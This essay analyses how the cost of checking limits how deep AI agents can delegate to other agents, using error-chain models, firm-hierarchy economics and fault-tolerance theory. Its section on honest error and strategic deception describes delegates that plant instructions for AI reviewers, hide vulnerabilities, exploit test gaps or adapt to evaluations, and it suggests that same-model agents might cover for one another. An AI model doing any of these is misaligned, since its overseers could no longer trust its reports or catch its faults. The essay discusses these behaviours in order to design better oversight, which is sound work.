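# The cost of verification as a limit on how far AI systems can delegate to other AI systems

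## What does it mean to delegate, and what does a check cost?

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by planning, using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and acting on the results. Agents can also delegate parts of their work to other agents, which lets a system take on more than one agent could handle. Whoever delegates then has to accept or reject a result that someone else produced. Verification is the work of making that decision well. It takes computation, time and often human attention, and some economists regard its cost as the main limit on what AI agents can contribute. A narrower question is whether that cost limits how many times agents can pass work on before the result is no longer safe to rely on.

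A person asks an agent for a report on the electric bicycle market. The agent splits the research among three others. One looks up past sales, one studies the competitors and one forecasts demand. The forecasting agent gathers its figures and hands the arithmetic to a fifth agent. Each agent returns its results to the agent that gave it the task, and the first agent writes the report.

A principal is a person or AI agent that hands over a task and answers for the result. A delegate is the agent that receives the task. The forecasting agent is both, since it works for the lead agent and hands work to the arithmetic agent. Delegation depth is the number of AI-to-AI hand-offs between the agent that the person instructs and the agent that does the work. The lead agent, which writes the report, works at depth 0, the three researchers at depth 1, and the arithmetic agent at depth 2. Fan-out is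 the number of delegates that one agent hands parts of its task to, which is three for the lead agent and one for the forecasting agent.

Neither the number of agents nor the length of a task determines the depth of delegation. If a lead agent divides the research among fifty others and none of them delegates further, the system has 51 agents but a depth of only 1. Five agents in a single line, each delegating to the next, reach a depth of 4. An agent that works alone for two days is still at depth 0. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) makes a similar distinction. In the system it describes, every delegate has the same tools as its parent and the same ability to create delegates, but the decomposition counts as truly recursive only when delegates create delegates of their own.

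### What a check costs

A check is any procedure that accepts or rejects a delegate's work, such as a test, a proof check, a review or an audit. Its detection rate is the share of faulty work that it rejects, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct work that it rejects. Judging a check requires both rates. For example, a check that rejects everything has a perfect detection rate and takes no effort to run, but it is useless because it also rejects all correct work.

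Language models used as checkers can accept wrong answers and reject right ones, and the rates of these two errors can differ widely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable checkers in model training, includes a model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Another model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The second model was tested on wrong answers that researchers had made by corrupting text, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Still, if 20 of every 100 answers were wrong, the first checker would pass about 74 answers, 7 of them wrong. The second would pass about 49, with fewer than one wrong on average, but it would reject 31 right answers that someone would then have to redo or re-examine.

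A principal can also combine a fallible check that uses few resources with a reliable one that uses more, and run the second only in doubtful cases. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) measures how often such a policy accepts incorrect work, rejects correct work and uses the reliable check. Lowering both error rates far enough may require using the reliable check more often.

What a check requires depends on the work being checked. Repeating the arithmetic for the bicycle report takes only computation. Reading the section on competitors takes a person's time, and noticing that it omits an important one takes someone who knows the trade. Checking the forecast means waiting a year for the actual sales. The past sales figures may come from a subscription database that the person cannot open, so checking them would also require getting access.

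Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put several of these items into one formula for human checking:

cost to verify = *w*(*S*) × *t* / *S*

Here *t* is the time before the truth about an outcome comes out, which is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. *S* is the checker's experience, and *w*(*S*) is the wage for that level of experience. The cost includes waiting as well as active work, because someone carries the risk of an undetected error in the meantime. Experience shortens the wait, since an expert can foresee how things will turn out, but if wages rise faster than experience, a better checker makes the check more expensive. A task becomes economically unverifiable when checking it costs more than anyone would pay. The formula suits the forecast far better than the arithmetic, which a machine can check without anyone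 paying an expert.

As a check becomes more thorough, each additional error takes more effort to catch. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who hands a task to an AI system and puts effort *s*, between 0 and 1, into checking the output. One common form for the probability of catching an error is 1 − e^(−α*s*), where α is the worker's skill at checking. Early effort catches the obvious errors, while later effort catches fewer and involves more work, such as recomputing the result, comparing it with outside sources or consulting an expert. Under this formula, detecting a share *q* of errors takes effort −ln(1 − *q*)/α. Going from 90% to 99% therefore takes as much extra effort as going from zero to 90%, and reaching 99.9% takes as much again. Since effort cannot exceed 1, a worker with α = 2 can catch at most 86% of errors.

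The model also shows why a sensible principal may check too little. Huang and colleagues give an illustration with a similar curve, 1 − 1/(1 + 2α*s*), in which the AI system succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The worker gains 8 units from a success, loses 6 from a failure, and loses *s* by checking. If the worker also loses 2.5 units by doing the task by hand, a worker with α = 1 does best to stop at a detection rate of about 58%, and one with α below about 0.18 does best to delegate without checking. Compared with doing the task by hand, delegating without checking leaves the worker 1.1 units better off and the employer, who has more to lose from a failure, 1.85 units worse off. An agent in the middle of a chain may be in the same position as this worker if its instructions or training reward it for saving computation, because the harm from a missed fault falls mostly on those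 above it.

### Verification in "Intelligent AI Delegation"

The studies above deal with a single hand-off. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a design proposal by researchers at Google DeepMind, extends the problem to networks of agents that may belong to different owners. It lists eleven properties of a task, including complexity, criticality, reversibility and verifiability, which it defines as the difficulty and cost of validating an outcome. A mathematical proof is highly verifiable, so the principal does not have to trust the delegate that wrote it. Open-ended research is hard to verify, so it requires either a trusted delegate or expensive oversight.

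*How agents can delegate better* (Tomasev and Yadav, 2026) proposes a rule called "contract-first decomposition," under which an agent should delegate a task only if it can verify the outcome precisely. If it cannot, it should keep splitting the task until every piece fits an available check, such as a unit test or a formal proof. However, pieces that each pass their checks can still combine into a wrong result. For example, two researchers may each deliver correct sales figures but for different years, which makes the total wrong. Some pieces also resist splitting. The paper acknowledges that it may not be possible to make every part of a plan reliably gradable, and suggests spending human time on the parts that remain subjective. For small, routine tasks, negotiating and checking can take more effort than the task is worth, and the agent should then do the work itself.

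Tomašev and colleagues distinguish four kinds of verification, including direct inspection and third-party audit. The principal can inspect a result directly when it has the ability, tools and authority to judge it, as when the forecasting agent reruns the sums. Otherwise, it can have a specialised agent, a human expert or a panel audit the result.

Cryptographic proof allows a delegate to show that a given program, run on a given input, produced a given output, without revealing the data. In the bicycle report, this would confirm the arithmetic, but not that the sales figures were true or that the program was the right one for the purpose. Game-theoretic consensus has several agents work on the same question and rewards those whose answer matches the majority, on the assumption that the truth is the easiest answer for them to converge on. That assumption depends on the agents being independent.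 Agents built on the same model may make the same mistake and agree on a wrong answer, and Tomašev and colleagues list reliance on a few underlying models among the threats to agent networks. They call the delay and computation that both methods add a "reliability premium", which they consider justified mainly for critical work.

When a delegate delegates in turn, checking becomes recursive. Suppose the lead agent (A) delegates to the forecasting agent (B), which delegates to the arithmetic agent (C). A has no agreement with C and may be unable to see C's work, and B may not want to reveal who its supplier is. B therefore checks C's work and signs a report on the result. A checks B's own work, then uses the signed reports to judge whether B checked C properly. In one example from the paper, the report lists a sub-task as complete, with a quality score of 0.87 and 5 GPU-hours of computation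 used. The signature shows who issued the report and that nobody has altered it. The accuracy of the score depends on how well B checks, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify B's monitoring. A doesn't have to inspect every agent below it, but if B misses a fault, A receives the faulty work with B's approval, and such misses can accumulate as the chain of delegation grows.

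Liability follows the same path. If mistakes in C's sums spoil the report, A holds B responsible, and B seeks recourse from C. In a long chain, nobody can reasonably expect the person to audit an agent many hand-offs away. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything downstream or stop and ask the person for renewed authority. Such rules give B a reason to check C, but they do not make C's faults easier to find, and compensation is a poor remedy when an agent has done something irreversible.

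### Honest error and strategic deception

The effort a check takes depends on the kind of fault it has to catch. An honest delegate makes mistakes where the work is hard, whether or not anyone will look there, but a delegate that aims to pass the check will put its faults in parts of the work the check doesn't cover.

Auditors have long drawn this distinction, separating fraud from error by intent. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard on auditors' responsibilities for fraud, *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), says that auditors are more likely to miss a misstatement caused by fraud than one caused by error, and that procedures that detect errors may not detect fraud. The risk is greater still when managers commit the fraud, because they can manipulate records or override controls. An agent in B's position has a comparable advantage because it writes the report that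 A uses to judge C.

Measurements on language models support this warning. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a single symbol or a stock opening phrase raised the average rate of false acceptance to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for o1. These are old models, but the larger checkers were not reliably safer. Anyone who had measured only how often these checkers caught honest mistakes would have badly overestimated the protection they gave.

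Intent is hard to judge in software, and a checker may not need to judge it. It matters more whether the faults depend on how the work is checked. A model rewarded in training for passing a test can learn to exploit gaps in the test without anything like a plan to deceive. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they cite experiments in which models adapted their behaviour to evaluations. They also describe delegates that plant instructions to an AI reviewer in their work, and delegates that complete the task correctly but hide a vulnerability for later use. Rerunning the arithmetic catches a wrong sum whatever caused it. Reading the report for plausibility may catch a misplaced decimal point, but it is unlikely to catch a false figure that the delegate chose because it looks plausible.

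### What would make checking the binding constraint

Checking can take a lot of resources without being what limits delegation. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) faced a similar problem in working out which of many obstacles keeps a poor country poor. They assign each obstacle a multiplier, λ, equal to the direct gain from easing it slightly. An obstacle that holds nothing back has a λ of zero. The most binding constraint is the one with the largest λ, which need not be the largest obstacle. For example, very high taxes on foreign borrowing may do little harm in a country where businesses see little worth investing in.

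The goal in a chain of agents is to increase the greatest depth at which the result is still reliable enough for the person to accept. The cost of checking is the binding constraint if lowering it would allow deeper delegation, while relaxing any other limit would not. Suppose the cost of checking limits depth to 3, running costs limit it to 5, and communication losses limit it to 6. The chain can then safely reach 3. Clearer messages would not help, and cheaper checks would help only up to 5, where running costs become the limit. Real limits are less separate, because cheaper computation lowers both the cost of running agents and the cost of any check an agent performs. Catalini and colleagues call human verification capacity the binding constraint on economic growth, based on a theoretical model in which checking depends on scarce human time. Their claim does not establish that verification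 is the binding constraint on delegation depth, for which there are at least three other candidates.

A language model's context is the text it can take into account at once. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) starts from a theorem of information theory that messages derived from a text cannot contain more information about the answer than the text itself. An agent that used its context perfectly would therefore gain no information from delegates' summaries of that context. Real models use long contexts imperfectly, and when their performance deteriorates far enough, dividing the work among agents can recover more of the relevant information. Context limits are thus a reason to delegate, but they also restrict how many results, and how much supporting evidence, a principal can take in.

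The evidence on communication loss is mixed. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) cites a study in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages of delegation. In its own experiments, a strong model that relayed information through six hand-offs kept recall at 0.973 or higher. But relaying a given text may be the easy case. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested how well agents passed on rules they had to work out for themselves, and found a loss in all six models.

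Running cost is the third candidate. *Spine* (2026) notes that dividing a task more finely among child agents requires more agent runs and more messages, some of which add little. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) caps the depth of recursion to keep computation bounded, and *Recursive Agent Harnesses* has a similar cap to stop the tree of agents from growing without limit, but neither cap is a response to the cost of checking.

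An experiment could test whether the cost of verification limits how deep delegation chains get. On tasks with known answers, researchers could give every principal a free and perfect check of each piece of work, then compare the depth chains reach with and without it. If the free check made no difference, something other than verification would have to be limiting the depth.

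## How does depth affect reliability and the total cost of checking?

A simple model gives a rough idea of how fast reliability falls as agents pass work on to other agents. Calculations in this section without a named source are original illustrations that use assumed numbers.

### Errors along a chain

Suppose each hand-off independently has probability *p* of adding no fault to the result. A chain of depth *d* then gives a correct result with probability *p*^*d*. At *p* = 0.95, two hand-offs give 0.903 and three give 0.857, so a person who wants at least a 90% chance of a correct result can allow at most two. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) estimates that an agent correctly understands a brief from another agent with probability 0.939, which is close to the 0.95 assumed here.

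If a check after each hand-off catches a share *c* of the faults, and those faults are repaired, the chance that a hand-off leaves a fault behind falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). When the check catches half the faults, each hand-off succeeds with probability 0.975, and the limit rises from 2 hand-offs to 4. The limit is 21 if the check catches 90% of faults and 210 if it catches 99%.

The depth a chain can reach grows about tenfold each time the share of missed faults falls tenfold. Under the effort curve that Huang and colleagues use, each tenfold fall takes the same extra effort. As long as that curve holds, a modest increase in effort per hand-off allows a much longer chain, so the effort of checking only weakly limits depth.

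Extra checks allow less depth when checkers share blind spots. Suppose every available checker misses the same tenth of all faults, and each check catches half of the other faults that remain. One check per hand-off then allows a depth of 3, five allow 16, ten allow 20 and fourteen allow 21. More checks cannot extend the chain past 21, because each hand-off still adds an undetectable fault with probability 0.005. Without the blind spots, ten such checks would allow more than 2,000 hand-offs. Extra checks also reject correct work. If each has a false rejection rate of 5%, correct work passes all ten only 60% of the time.

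### Counting the checks in a tree

An agent usually delegates to several others. Suppose a job has 1,000 pieces, each agent above depth 3 delegates to ten others, and each agent at depth 3 does one piece. This gives 10 agents at depth 1, 100 at depth 2 and 1,000 at depth 3. If agents check only their direct delegates, the job takes 1,110 checks, one for each result. If every agent checks everything below it, each result gets one check at depth 1, two at depth 2 and three at depth 3, and the total is (10 × 1) + (100 × 2) + (1,000 × 3) = 3,210.

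The first total barely depends on depth. With *N* pieces of work and fan-out *b*, it is *N* + *N*/*b* + *N*/*b*² and so on, which stays below *N* × *b*/(*b* − 1) however many levels the tree has. This limit is about 1.11 checks per piece at a fan-out of 10 and 2 at a fan-out of 2. The second total grows roughly in proportion to depth. The table compares four ways to organise 1,024 pieces of work. Its last column assumes that each check takes one unit of time, that agents check their direct delegates one at a time, and that all agents at the same depth check at the same time.

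| Fan-out | Depth | Checks of direct delegates only | Checks of everything below | Time to check direct delegates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 32 | 2 | 1,056 | 2,080 | 64 |
| 4 | 5 | 1,364 | 6,372 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 2,046 | 18,434 | 20 |

The number of checks alone therefore does not stop delegation. A principal who has the resources for two checks per piece of work has enough at any depth, and some depth saves much time. The two-check bound does not apply to a single line of agents, where every hand-off adds a check but no piece of work.

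Reliability is harder to achieve in a tree than in a chain. If one wrong piece spoils the whole result, all 1,110 hand-offs in the first example have to succeed, not only the three on a single path. With *p* = 0.95, checks would have to catch 99.8% of faults to give a 90% chance of a correct result. A lead agent that delegated directly to 1,000 others would need almost the same detection rate, so the requirement comes mainly from the size of the job, and depth adds little to it.

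### When each level costs more to check

Depth does become expensive if each additional level costs more to check than the one before. Let the first level cost *v* and let the cost multiply by *g* at each further level. Checking *d* levels then costs *v*(*g*^*d* − 1)/(*g* − 1), so a budget *B* allows a depth of

log_*g*(1 + *B*(*g* − 1)/*v*)

rounded down to a whole number. With *g* = 2 and *B* = 31*v*, the depth is 5, since 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31. A sixth level would take the bill to 63*v*, so the person would have to roughly double the budget to go one level deeper. If every level cost the same, the original budget would pay for 31 levels. If costs fell from level to level, the total would never exceed *v*/(1 − *g*).

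Whether *g* exceeds 1 in a tree depends on what the higher-level agents have to check. Each level has 1/*b* as many checking agents as the level below, so it costs more in total only if each agent's checking costs more than *b* times as much. The cost per agent rises by much less than a factor of *b* if agents read only short summaries, and by exactly *b* if they reread all the work below them, in which case every level costs the same.

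Checking pieces for conflicts with each other can take far more work than checking each piece alone. Ten pieces form 45 pairs, 100 form 4,950 and 1,000 form 499,500. If any piece can conflict with any other, as when two researchers report sales for different years, then with a fan-out of 10, each agent one level up has about a hundred times as many pairs to compare. That level has a tenth as many agents, so its total work is about ten times greater. If the specification fixes the year in advance, agents don't have to compare pairs for this conflict, because each can check its own delegates' figures against the specification.

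### Checking the checkers

A principal may also need to know whether its delegates checked their own delegates properly. Suppose that checking the work takes effort *V*, checking those checks takes *rV*, and each further level of checking takes *r* times the effort of the level before it. If *r* is below 1, the total effort is *V*(1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = *V*/(1 − *r*). This is 11% more than *V* when *r* is 0.1, twice *V* when *r* is 0.5, and ten times *V* when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit as levels are added.

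A share of 1 is plausible. If the only way to assess a review is to repeat it, the second review takes as much effort as the first, and so does the third. The principal then has to trust some checker without checking it. Sampling the reviews, or using checks whose results need little inspection, keeps *r* below 1.

### Loss of control in hierarchies

Economists met the same problem in large firms. *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) defines control as the fraction *a* of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. Across *n* layers, the top manager's control falls to *a*^(*n* − 1), which is equivalent to the chain model. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) gives an example in which 90% of instructions survive the first step down and 95% of those survive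 the second, so 85.5% reach the worker intact. Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed a story or drawing along a line. In one, eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing, and an owl became a recognisable cat.

The limit in Williamson's theory comes from profit, not from a required level of reliability. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) gives a version in which each manager supervises *s* people, a fraction *a* of the manager's intentions reaches the next layer, and a firm with *n* layers produces (*a* × *s*)^(*n* − 1). Suppose that *s* is 10 and *a* is 0.9, that pay rises by half with each layer, and that a production worker earns half of what the worker would produce under full control. The most profitable firm then has five layers and 10,000 production workers, although only 66% of the top manager's intentions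 reach them. At the same rate of loss, someone who wanted a 90% chance of a correct report could allow only one hand-off. One serious fault may make a report worthless, while a firm can still profit from many workers who each do somewhat less than the owner wants.

Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, asked whether the need for supervision limits a firm's size. In their model, as Mookherjee describes it, supervisors monitor employees at random, and the firm withholds pay for any time it finds they did not work. Those above the supervisors monitor them in the same way. If the owner earns more by hiring and supervising workers than by working alone, the firm can repeat this arrangement at every layer, and its profit grows without limit.

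The result reverses if employees know exactly when someone is watching, because they then work only at those times. Every hour of work takes an hour of supervision, which in turn takes an hour of supervision from the layer above, so *r* = 1. The owner's limited hours therefore limit the size of the firm. With random monitoring, one supervisor can keep several people working, so *r* falls below 1 and the limit disappears.

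Economists disagree about how much this result proves. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn argue that it holds only under bold additional assumptions, and cite a 1981 paper by Camacho and White as a mathematical refutation. Mookherjee reports that it still holds after several changes that make the model more realistic, such as judging supervisors by the output of the workers below them.

The effect of adding layers depends heavily on what the middle layers do. In a 1994 model by Yingyi Qian, which Mookherjee also reviews, the firm's revenue depends on the efforts of all layers multiplied together. If nobody can work at full effort, each added layer reduces revenue per worker, so the firm's size is again limited. Mookherjee objects that the model does not explain why a supervisor's effort should matter beyond its effect on the people supervised. In a chain of AI agents, it can matter directly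 because a middle agent rewrites the task for its delegates and merges what they return, and it can introduce faults in either step. Qian's assumption therefore fits such a chain better than one whose middle layers only supervise.

Time is the other consideration. In *Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy*, Keren and Levhari (1979) choose the shape of an organisation to minimise the sum of wages and the cost of slow decisions. They find that managers should generally have more direct subordinates the closer they are to the bottom. As speed becomes more important than wages, the best number becomes more even across levels. They see some support for this in businesses, where managers tend to have more subordinates towards the bottom, and in armies, where the numbers are more uniform. A tree of agents involves a similar choice, since a fan-out of 4 in the table requires more checks than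 a fan-out of 32 but finishes sooner. In *The Internal Organization of the Firm and the Shape of Average Costs*, Keren and Levhari (1983) find that firm size is limited under some reasonable conditions but not all.

### Reliable results from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann reached a more hopeful conclusion about machines. In his lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952; published in 1956), he considered networks of simple components that each fail independently with probability ε. One such component is a majority gate, which takes three signals and passes on the value that at least two of them carry.

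Suppose a gate fails with probability ε and each of its three incoming signals is wrong with probability at most η. In general, one wrong signal can be enough to spoil the output, so the error can be as large as ε + 3η, which is more than η, and errors build up with depth. But if all three signals should be the same and their errors are independent, at least two must be wrong at once to spoil a majority vote. The error is then at most ε + 3η², which can be smaller than η. For example, with gates that fail 1% of the time, an error of 10% falls to 3.7% after one round of voting, 1.4% after two and 1.1% after three, then stays near 1% however many rounds follow. Voting works only if ε is below 1/6. At or above that level, the signal gradually becomes no better than a coin toss.

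Preserving a signal is easier than computing with it, because a computation also has to combine signals that are not copies of one another. Von Neumann's first construction for arbitrary computations required ε below 0.0073, and its output could never be more reliable than its last component. It also roughly tripled the number of components for each additional step of depth, which von Neumann called impractical. His second design, multiplexing, carries each signal on a large bundle of lines and alternates components that compute with "restoring organs" that bring stray lines back into agreement with the majority. *Self-correcting two-dimensional arrays* (Gacs, 1989) puts the size of von Neumann's reliable circuit at the order of *N* log *N* components for an original with *N*, a much smaller increase.

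Later researchers worked out how much noise such systems can tolerate. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (Unger, 2007) reviews these results and adds one for formulas, which are tree-shaped circuits. The threshold for formulas is exactly 1/6 with three-input gates and about 8.9% with two-input gates. Below the threshold, a suitable formula can compute any function with bounded error. At or above it, a formula can achieve a given level of accuracy only for functions that depend on a limited number of inputs. For circuits in general, Evans and Schulman showed that reliable computation is impossible above a certain noise level, about 21% for three-input gates. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) notes that below von Neumann's threshold the noisy circuit need only be deeper than the noiseless one by a constant factor,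 so whether a deep circuit can work depends on the quality of its parts rather than its depth.

The same reasoning does not carry over directly to delegation because, as He points out, the inputs to a gate in a fault-tolerant circuit are redundant copies, whereas an agent's delegates work on different subtasks. If the agent studying competitors makes a mistake, a majority vote cannot correct it, because the agent reporting sales figures is answering a different question. An ordinary tree of agents therefore falls under the general case, in which errors add up.

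A principal can add redundancy by giving the same subtask to several agents. Suppose a report has ten parts, each correct with probability 0.95. All ten are correct 60% of the time. If three independent agents do each part and a perfect voter takes the majority, the figure rises to 93%, but this takes 30 agents instead of 10. If a tenth of the faults affect every copy of a part, the figure is only 90%, and adding more copies cannot raise it above 95%.

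*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested voting on a real task, in which three AI models read web pages about chemicals and extracted the official hazard codes. On substances with two or more codes, the best model failed in none of 70 runs, the second in 7 of 69 and the weakest in 30 of 70. The majority vote failed in 1 of 70. Voting protected the system against its weakest member but did not clearly improve on the best one. The models were small or old and the test covered only nine substances, so the numbers may not hold elsewhere. The study also makes two more general points, that copies of the last agent cannot correct an error they all received from an earlier stage, and that a system cannot be more reliable than the component that counts the votes.

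Checking can also improve reliability, and it doesn't require a second copy of the work because a checker can compare the work with its specification. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a counterpart of von Neumann's threshold for problem-solving, with verification acting as error correction. It measures a checker by its likelihood ratio, the chance that it accepts correct work divided by the chance that it accepts faulty work. When work passes the check, the odds that it is correct are multiplied by this ratio. For example, a checker that accepts 90% of correct work and 10% of faulty work has a ratio of 9, so passing its check raises the odds that a result is correct from 4:1 to 36:1.

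The chain model can include this effect. So far, a fault missed at one hand-off has stayed in the result for good. If each check instead covers the whole result so far and catches half of the faults in it, old and new, a missed fault can still be caught at any later hand-off. With *p* = 0.95, the error then levels off at about 4.8%, so the chain stays above 95% reliability at any depth. However, each check covers more work than the one before, so the cost of a level may rise with depth. Blind spots also bring back the limit on depth. If a tenth of faults escape every checker and each check catches 90% of the rest, the chain can again go only about 20 hand-offs deep.

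### Which assumptions fail for AI agents

The chain model's least realistic assumption is that agents fail independently. Elina (2026), in *Maat*, uses the formula *p*^*n* for a sequence of agents only as intuition, because agents build on earlier agents' output and can amplify an early mistake. The model also treats every fault as a complete failure. It is therefore too pessimistic when a fault is harmless or a later agent happens to correct it, and it understates the damage when a small early error spreads through everything that follows.

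Correlated failures make chains more reliable on average but votes less reliable. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with *p* = 1, and half are hard, with *p* = 0.9. The average is still 0.95, but a chain of ten hand-offs succeeds 67% of the time, rather than the 60% expected if failures were independent, because the failures fall on the same tasks. On hard tasks, the chain succeeds only 35% of the time. In a vote, correlation removes the benefit of having several agents. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) describes copies of one unchanging model as a "maximally correlated ensemble", the worst case for majority voting.

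*p* is not a single fixed number either. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that average accuracy does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. A principal can avoid delegating tasks on which failure is predictable, or check them more thoroughly, but random failures require checks on every task. *p* may also change with depth, because smaller subtasks can be easier to do, while instructions that have passed through several agents can be harder to follow correctly.

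Noise thresholds also assume that faults occur at random. Von Neumann's multiplexing design depends on this, so it repeatedly shuffles the lines to keep errors from clustering. A deceptive delegate's faults are not random, so we can't use the detection rate for honest mistakes to determine how deep the chain can safely go.

Theories of the firm make assumptions about motives that may not fit AI agents. Calvo and Wellisz assume that supervisors report honestly. Mookherjee describes later work in which a worker bribes a supervisor to hide evidence. In one example, such collusion limits the firm's size because audits at successive layers become less likely to expose it as the firm grows. AI agents built on the same model might cover for one another without a bribe if their training had given them a common aim. In Calvo and Wellisz's model, random monitoring keeps employees working because they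 lose pay if a supervisor catches them idle. An AI agent has no pay to lose, so random checks can find its faults but will prevent them only if its training has made it work more carefully when a check is possible.

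## When is checking cheaper than doing the work?

Delegation is attractive when checking a result takes much less effort than producing it. If a result takes ten hours to produce and one hour to check, the ratio of checking to production is 0.1, and the principal gets a result it can rely on for a tenth of the effort. At a ratio of 1, a principal that checks thoroughly saves no effort, although it may still gain from a delegate with skills it lacks.

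### Why some work is easy to check

Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives sudoku as an example of work that takes a long time to do and almost no time to check. A sudoku is a 9 × 9 grid with a few digits filled in, and the solver has to complete it so that every row, column and 3 × 3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. This involves trying candidates, following their consequences and backtracking. However hard the puzzle was, the checker only has to read 27 groups of nine digits and confirm that the original digits are still there.

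*Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives a more extreme example. Someone multiplies two prime numbers of 1,000 digits each and publishes the product. Anyone who receives the two primes can confirm them by multiplying. Long multiplication takes about a million single-digit multiplications, which a computer can do in a split second. Recovering the primes from the product alone is practically impossible, and much of the internet's security depends on that.

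Checking takes much less effort than doing the work when most of the work went into finding an answer and the answer itself is short, because the checker skips the search. Copying a table of figures involves no search, so checking the copy takes about as long as making it.

Computer scientists describe this asymmetry with two classes of yes-or-no problems. A problem is in P if a program can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. Formally, a set *L* of inputs is in NP if there is a polynomial *p* and a polynomial-time checker *V* such that

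*x* is in *L* exactly when *V*(*x*, *w*) accepts for some *w* of length at most *p*(|*x*|)

For sudokus of any size, *x* is the puzzle, *w* is a completed grid, and the question is whether the puzzle has a solution. Every problem in P is also in NP, since the checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, which would mean that for some problems, solutions are easy to check but no general method finds them efficiently.

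The definition of NP covers only "yes" answers. To show that a puzzle has no solution, a delegate has to rule out every way of completing it, and nobody knows a short certificate for that in general. NP also describes how computing time grows as problems get larger, and doesn't give the ratio of checking time to solving time for a particular job. Most importantly, the definition applies only when the specification is a program, and no such program exists for "a good report on the electric bicycle market".

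### Work that is hard to check

Safety claims often resemble the claim that a puzzle has no solution, because one successful attack disproves them but no single test can prove them. Suppose a door controller has 64 on-off inputs, and its owner wants to know that no wrong combination opens the door. Trying all 2^64 combinations at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Analysing the design may be much faster, but by Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property. The usual way round this is for the delegate to supply a proof that a machine can check.

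To be sure of catching a subtle flaw in one step of a 200-step argument, a checker has to understand all 200 steps. That is still much less work than producing the argument if the author discarded ten failed versions first. If the author wrote it straight through and the checker has to reconstruct each step, checking takes about as much work as writing. It can take more when the flaw is an omission, because the checker then has to work out which cases the argument should have covered.

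The reliable way to check a research plan is to do the research. A plan that takes a day to write may take three months to carry out, so this check can take about ninety times as long as writing the plan. Reading the plan is much faster, but it is uncertain how reliably this detects flaws. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests such judgements on 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a conference. Its labels are based on reviewers' opinions, expressed as soundness scores.

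### The dispute over alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people intend. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, proposed that AI systems do most of this research while people evaluate it with AI assistance. The plan depends on work being easier to evaluate than to produce, which Leike thinks is true in many domains. Spectators can tell who is winning a game they could never play well. Buyers can compare smartphones they could not build, and employers can judge staff in much less time than the staff spend working.

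Academic review is Leike's closest comparison. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, while four three-hour reviews take 12, a ratio of about 0.012. Separate committees still agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, but much of that agreement could arise by chance because most papers are rejected. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the accepted papers are correct.

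Leike also argues, independently of these examples, that if nobody could recognise good alignment research, even someone who solved alignment without AI would be unable to convince the others.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, denies that checking is generally easier than doing the work. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show that solutions are usually easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually halts. Anyone can do this in one line, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts. Wentworth also makes a more practical argument from everyday products. A buyer can see at once that a keyboard types, but not whether years of use will injure the wrists, and people without expertise often don't know which questions to ask. An AI system could likewise deliver research that has every property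 people know how to check but lacks others that matter just as much.

Defenders of Leike's view reply that a principal can reject any program it doesn't understand and ask for a simpler one, so it doesn't have to judge every possible program. Leike also says that people should discard work they can't rigorously evaluate. This reply is sound when the delegate can produce a version that is easy to check, although the principal will reject some correct work. Defenders also point out that even when a keyboard has a hidden defect, finding the defect is no harder than designing a better keyboard.

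That last reply doesn't answer Wentworth's main concern. Suppose a system takes 10,000 hours to build and its worst flaw takes 5,000 hours to find. Checking is then easier than building, as Leike claims, but a principal with 100 hours still can't rely on the system. Leike compares the effort of checking with the effort of building, but safe delegation also requires the principal to be able to detect enough flaws with the resources available.

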